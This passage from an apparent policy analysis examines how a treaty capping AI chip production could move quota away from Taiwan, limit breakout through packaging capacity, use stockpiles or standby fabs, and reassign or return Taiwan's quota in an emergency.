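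The supply chain would still be narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Many steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer. ASML would remain the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines even if more countries had fabs, so a government that left the agreement could keep using the machines it had for a time but would struggle to get more.

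Negotiators could limit breakout further by keeping each site's packaging capacity close to its quota. A site with a quota of 750,000 chips a year and the capacity to package 900,000 could make only 150,000 extra chips in its first year outside the agreement, while one that can package 2.2 million could make 1.45 million extra. Fabs are harder to limit this way because most of their wafers go into other products.

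### Allowing equipment transfers without adding capacity

The draft agreement controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. It presumes approval for chip sales between parties, but the United States and China must both agree to a transfer of AI chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a fab can keep making them for many. A country could join the agreement, build a supply chain and then withdraw.

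The rule has a gap because it doesn't restrict parties from transferring equipment for other advanced chips to each other, and many of the same machines can make AI chips. The draft defines AI chipmaking equipment by its use, so a company could equip a fab for phone processors without approval and switch to AI processors later. If negotiators closed the gap by covering every machine that could make an AI chip, China could block equipment for much of America's ordinary chip industry. It might be enough to require approval for the equipment that packages processors with high-bandwidth memory, since that equipment has few other uses, and to register lithography machines without giving anyone a veto over them.

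New sites would then need an exception for packaging equipment. The council could approve machines for named sites in advance, on condition that TSMC retired equal capacity in Taiwan. To move 20 units of quota, TSMC would retire lines able to package 1 million chips a year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly let countries build new battleships mainly to replace old ones they scrapped.

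TSMC could send the retired machines to Arizona, which would make it easy to see that total capacity had not grown. But old machines might not suit new chips, and Taiwan could not take the work back if the new site failed. Keeping the old lines until the new ones had passed their tests would be safer, with a deadline of perhaps a year for retiring them so that TSMC did not keep both.

Equal retirement may also be too generous to the industry, because a tight cap would leave some of Taiwan's packaging lines idle from the start. Negotiators could require TSMC to retire two units of capacity for each unit it adds abroad until this surplus was gone.

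Retiring capacity in Taiwan keeps the world's total constant, but it doesn't stop a recipient from leaving the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concludes that agreements to transfer resources depend mainly on whether the recipient can show it won't use them against the sender, and that better technology will help only a little. Scher and Thiergart also find that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them. The exception should therefore cover only countries with a good record of accepting inspections. Barnett recommends a similar minimum standard, that equipment should go only to places likely to comply with future verification.

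### How China and others might see the move

No Chinese official seems to have commented publicly on moving AI chip quota to the United States, but China has clear reasons to object. Packaging plants in Arizona would give the United States a supply that China could not blockade, and China would no longer have most of the surviving production after an attack on Taiwan. The other likely recipients are American allies. According to the Stimson Center, Japan and South Korea have signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration, as has the Netherlands, where ASML is based. China could reasonably see the transfer as strengthening a rival bloc.

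China might also see an advantage, because the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it needed the island less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to persuade Beijing that the island's stability matters. That argument would be weaker after a large transfer.

China would probably ask for something in return, such as more quota for its own fabs or access to ASML's most advanced machines, the extreme ultraviolet models that the Dutch government has not allowed the company to sell there. Granting that access would be dangerous because it would remove one of the main limits on Chinese production if the agreement collapsed. A strict limit on spare packaging capacity in the United States would be a better offer because it would address China's fear of an American breakout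 without adding fabs anywhere.

Other governments might resent an allocation that rewarded a few rich countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that denying countries access to technology encourages them to build their own supply chains. If India or a European country received no quota, it might start a chip programme outside the agreement. Instead of a fab, negotiators could offer such countries a guaranteed supply of finished chips, which age within a few years.

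Fabs in rival countries could make the agreement more stable. If both the United States and China can make AI chips at home, neither can cut off the other by destroying or seizing Taiwan's fabs. Each also has less to gain by leaving, because the other can respond. But the same ability to respond could turn one violation into a race. Whether it does probably depends on how much spare capacity each side has. If both could raise output by only 20%, they would have time to negotiate after a violation, but if either could triple its output within months, the other would have a strong reason to act first.

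### Preparing for the loss of Taiwan without moving production

Governments could instead leave regular production in Taiwan and prepare for its loss. They could store chips, keep factories in reserve or agree that other places may use Taiwan's quota in an emergency. The table compares these options, assuming Taiwan makes 70 of 100 units, or 3.5 million chips a year. The stockpiles cover 16 weeks of Taiwan's output, the time it takes to make a new AI chip.

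| Option | Cost | Speed | Breakout risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million finished chips | About $32 billion | Days to weeks | High |
| Dies for 1.1 million chips | About $1 billion, without memory or packaging | About two months | Moderate |
| Standby fab | Perhaps $20 billion or more | At least four months | High |
| Standby packaging line | Probably much less than a fab | About two months, if dies are available | Moderate to high |
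| Emergency use of Taiwan's quota | Almost nothing in advance | About four months | Low without spare capacity |

Stockpiling finished chips is the fastest option but a poor one under a cap. A stockpile of 1.1 million would use more than a fifth of a year's production when chips were already scarce. The chips would also become outdated. If performance kept improving 1.6-fold a year, a chip stored for three years would do a quarter of the work of a new one. The owner could avoid most of this loss by selling the oldest chips each year and storing new ones.

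A short interruption hardly justifies the expense of a stockpile. In the earlier illustration, about 6% of the world's installed AI chips would wear out in 16 weeks, so most services could continue without one. But 1.1 million stored chips, about as many as China is known to have now, would be immediately useful to a government that left the agreement. The draft's cap clause is meant to prevent such a build-up. Inspectors could seal the warehouse, but a seal only shows that someone has opened it. Governments may also announce an emergency stockpile without using it. They could begin storing chips before the agreement starts to keep them outside it, a danger that Barnett identifies.

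Storing dies would be cheaper and safer. If each chip uses $1,000 worth of wafer, an illustrative figure, dies for 1.1 million chips would cost about $1.1 billion. Nobody could use them without memory and about two months of packaging and assembly. They would help only if packaging lines outside Taiwan had spare capacity.

Stockpiles have a mixed record. Nadaner, who argues for a chip reserve in *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, points out that the US government's reserve of protective medical equipment, created after the attacks of September 2001, was nearly empty when Covid-19 arrived. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) concludes that American industry uses too many kinds of chip to stockpile them all like oil, but that a limited reserve might be feasible. AI chips would suit such a reserve better than most chips because a few designs make up much of the supply.

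Governments could also store supplies for Taiwan's own fabs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends stockpiling only inputs that have no real substitute. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas* reports that Taiwan's chip industry association has asked its government for strategic reserves of helium and liquefied natural gas. Such reserves could keep the fabs running through a short blockade without adding to anyone's breakout capacity, but they would not help if an invasion destroyed the fabs.

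An idle fab is hard to justify because governments would be paying for a whole fab that earned nothing and gradually lost its trained staff and process knowledge. Inspectors could easily confirm that it was shut by using satellite images and electricity monitoring, a check that Barnett and colleagues rate as fully ready. But the owner could restart the fab after leaving the agreement.

It would make more sense to use a working fab that normally makes phone or computer chips and has already tested an AI design. This resembles the Hoover Institution's suggestion that some diversification could provide a core of capacity that can be expanded in a crisis. The fab would earn money in normal times, so governments would mainly have to pay for the design, the masks and a packaging line.

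That packaging line would be the main breakout risk. Inspectors could remove and store a part that the machines need, so that restarting them would take weeks. Governments could also put the spare line in a different country from the fab, so that neither country could finish extra chips alone. But the chips would then have to travel further in a crisis, and allies could still leave the agreement together. Iran's nuclear programme shows the limits of monitored storage. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran put thousands of surplus centrifuges into storage monitored by inspectors. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the next year Iran began installing centrifuges beyond what the agreement allowed.

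A treaty could easily let other places use Taiwan's quota in an emergency, but this right alone would not add any production capacity. Suppose places outside Taiwan have 30 units of quota and can package 36. If Taiwan's 70 units became available, they could make only 6 more. The right would therefore have to be combined with reserve packaging capacity and tested designs, and inspectors would already have to be at the reserve sites.

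These preparations seem most useful for an outage of several months to a year. They cannot replace regular supply during an outage of several years unless governments keep so much spare capacity that the cap no longer prevents a rapid breakout.

### Declaring an emergency and returning the quota

The draft agreement has no suitable procedure for reassigning quota. The council acts by consensus, so China could block the declaration of an emergency it had caused. If the United States could declare one alone, China would fear a false alarm. The head of the draft's technical body can make urgent changes for 30 days, but only to limits on training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters and restricted research. The draft does let parties move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards, which could help companies get finished chips out of Taiwan.

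A measurable trigger would avoid some of these problems. For example, the technical body could release Taiwan's unused quota if the island's exports of finished AI chips stayed below half their normal level for 60 days. The release would last 90 days at a time unless the whole council voted against it. An earthquake and a blockade would count equally, so nobody would have to assign blame. Fabs elsewhere could start extra wafers on the first day of the emergency and wait for permission to package them. If it ended quickly, they could store the dies under seal.

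A government or company might manipulate the trigger by holding back shipments from Taiwan to gain quota elsewhere, so inspectors should confirm that the fabs lacked power, supplies or access to ports. If fighting made inspections impossible, the absence of Taiwanese chips at foreign assembly plants could serve as evidence.

The treaty should also name in advance who may use the emergency quota. Dividing it in proportion to existing quotas could reward an attacker. If China had 6 of the 30 units outside Taiwan, it would be entitled to 14 of Taiwan's 70. China would object to receiving nothing, and a clause excluding whoever attacked Taiwan would bring back the argument over blame. A fixed limit for each place, based on inspector-approved reserve capacity, would be easier to apply.

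Returning the quota may be harder than releasing it, since the temporary holders would be earning scarcity rent and employing people. Taiwan would have good reason to fear that a temporary loss would become permanent. The treaty could reduce the emergency quota automatically as Taiwan recovered:

emergency quota = Taiwan's quota − Taiwan's current output

If Taiwan returned to 50 of its 70 units, the others could use at most 20. The technical body would recalculate this limit every three months. Companies could finish wafers already started, but any output above the cap would be deducted from their quota for the following year. They could also pay Taiwan part of the rent for as long as they used its quota.

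If the fabs were destroyed, Taiwan could keep its claim for ten years, about as long as Cancian's report suggests rebuilding might take. A conquest would be harder to handle, because the United States would not want the quota to pass to China. The treaty could promise the quota only to the company and authorities that held it before the conquest, but China might refuse to sign even a treaty with this wording.

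These procedures are most likely to work after an earthquake, a quarantine or a limited blockade. Barnett expects a direct war between the United States and China to make even basic diplomacy infeasible. The cap would probably collapse too, and each side would make as many chips as its surviving plants allowed.
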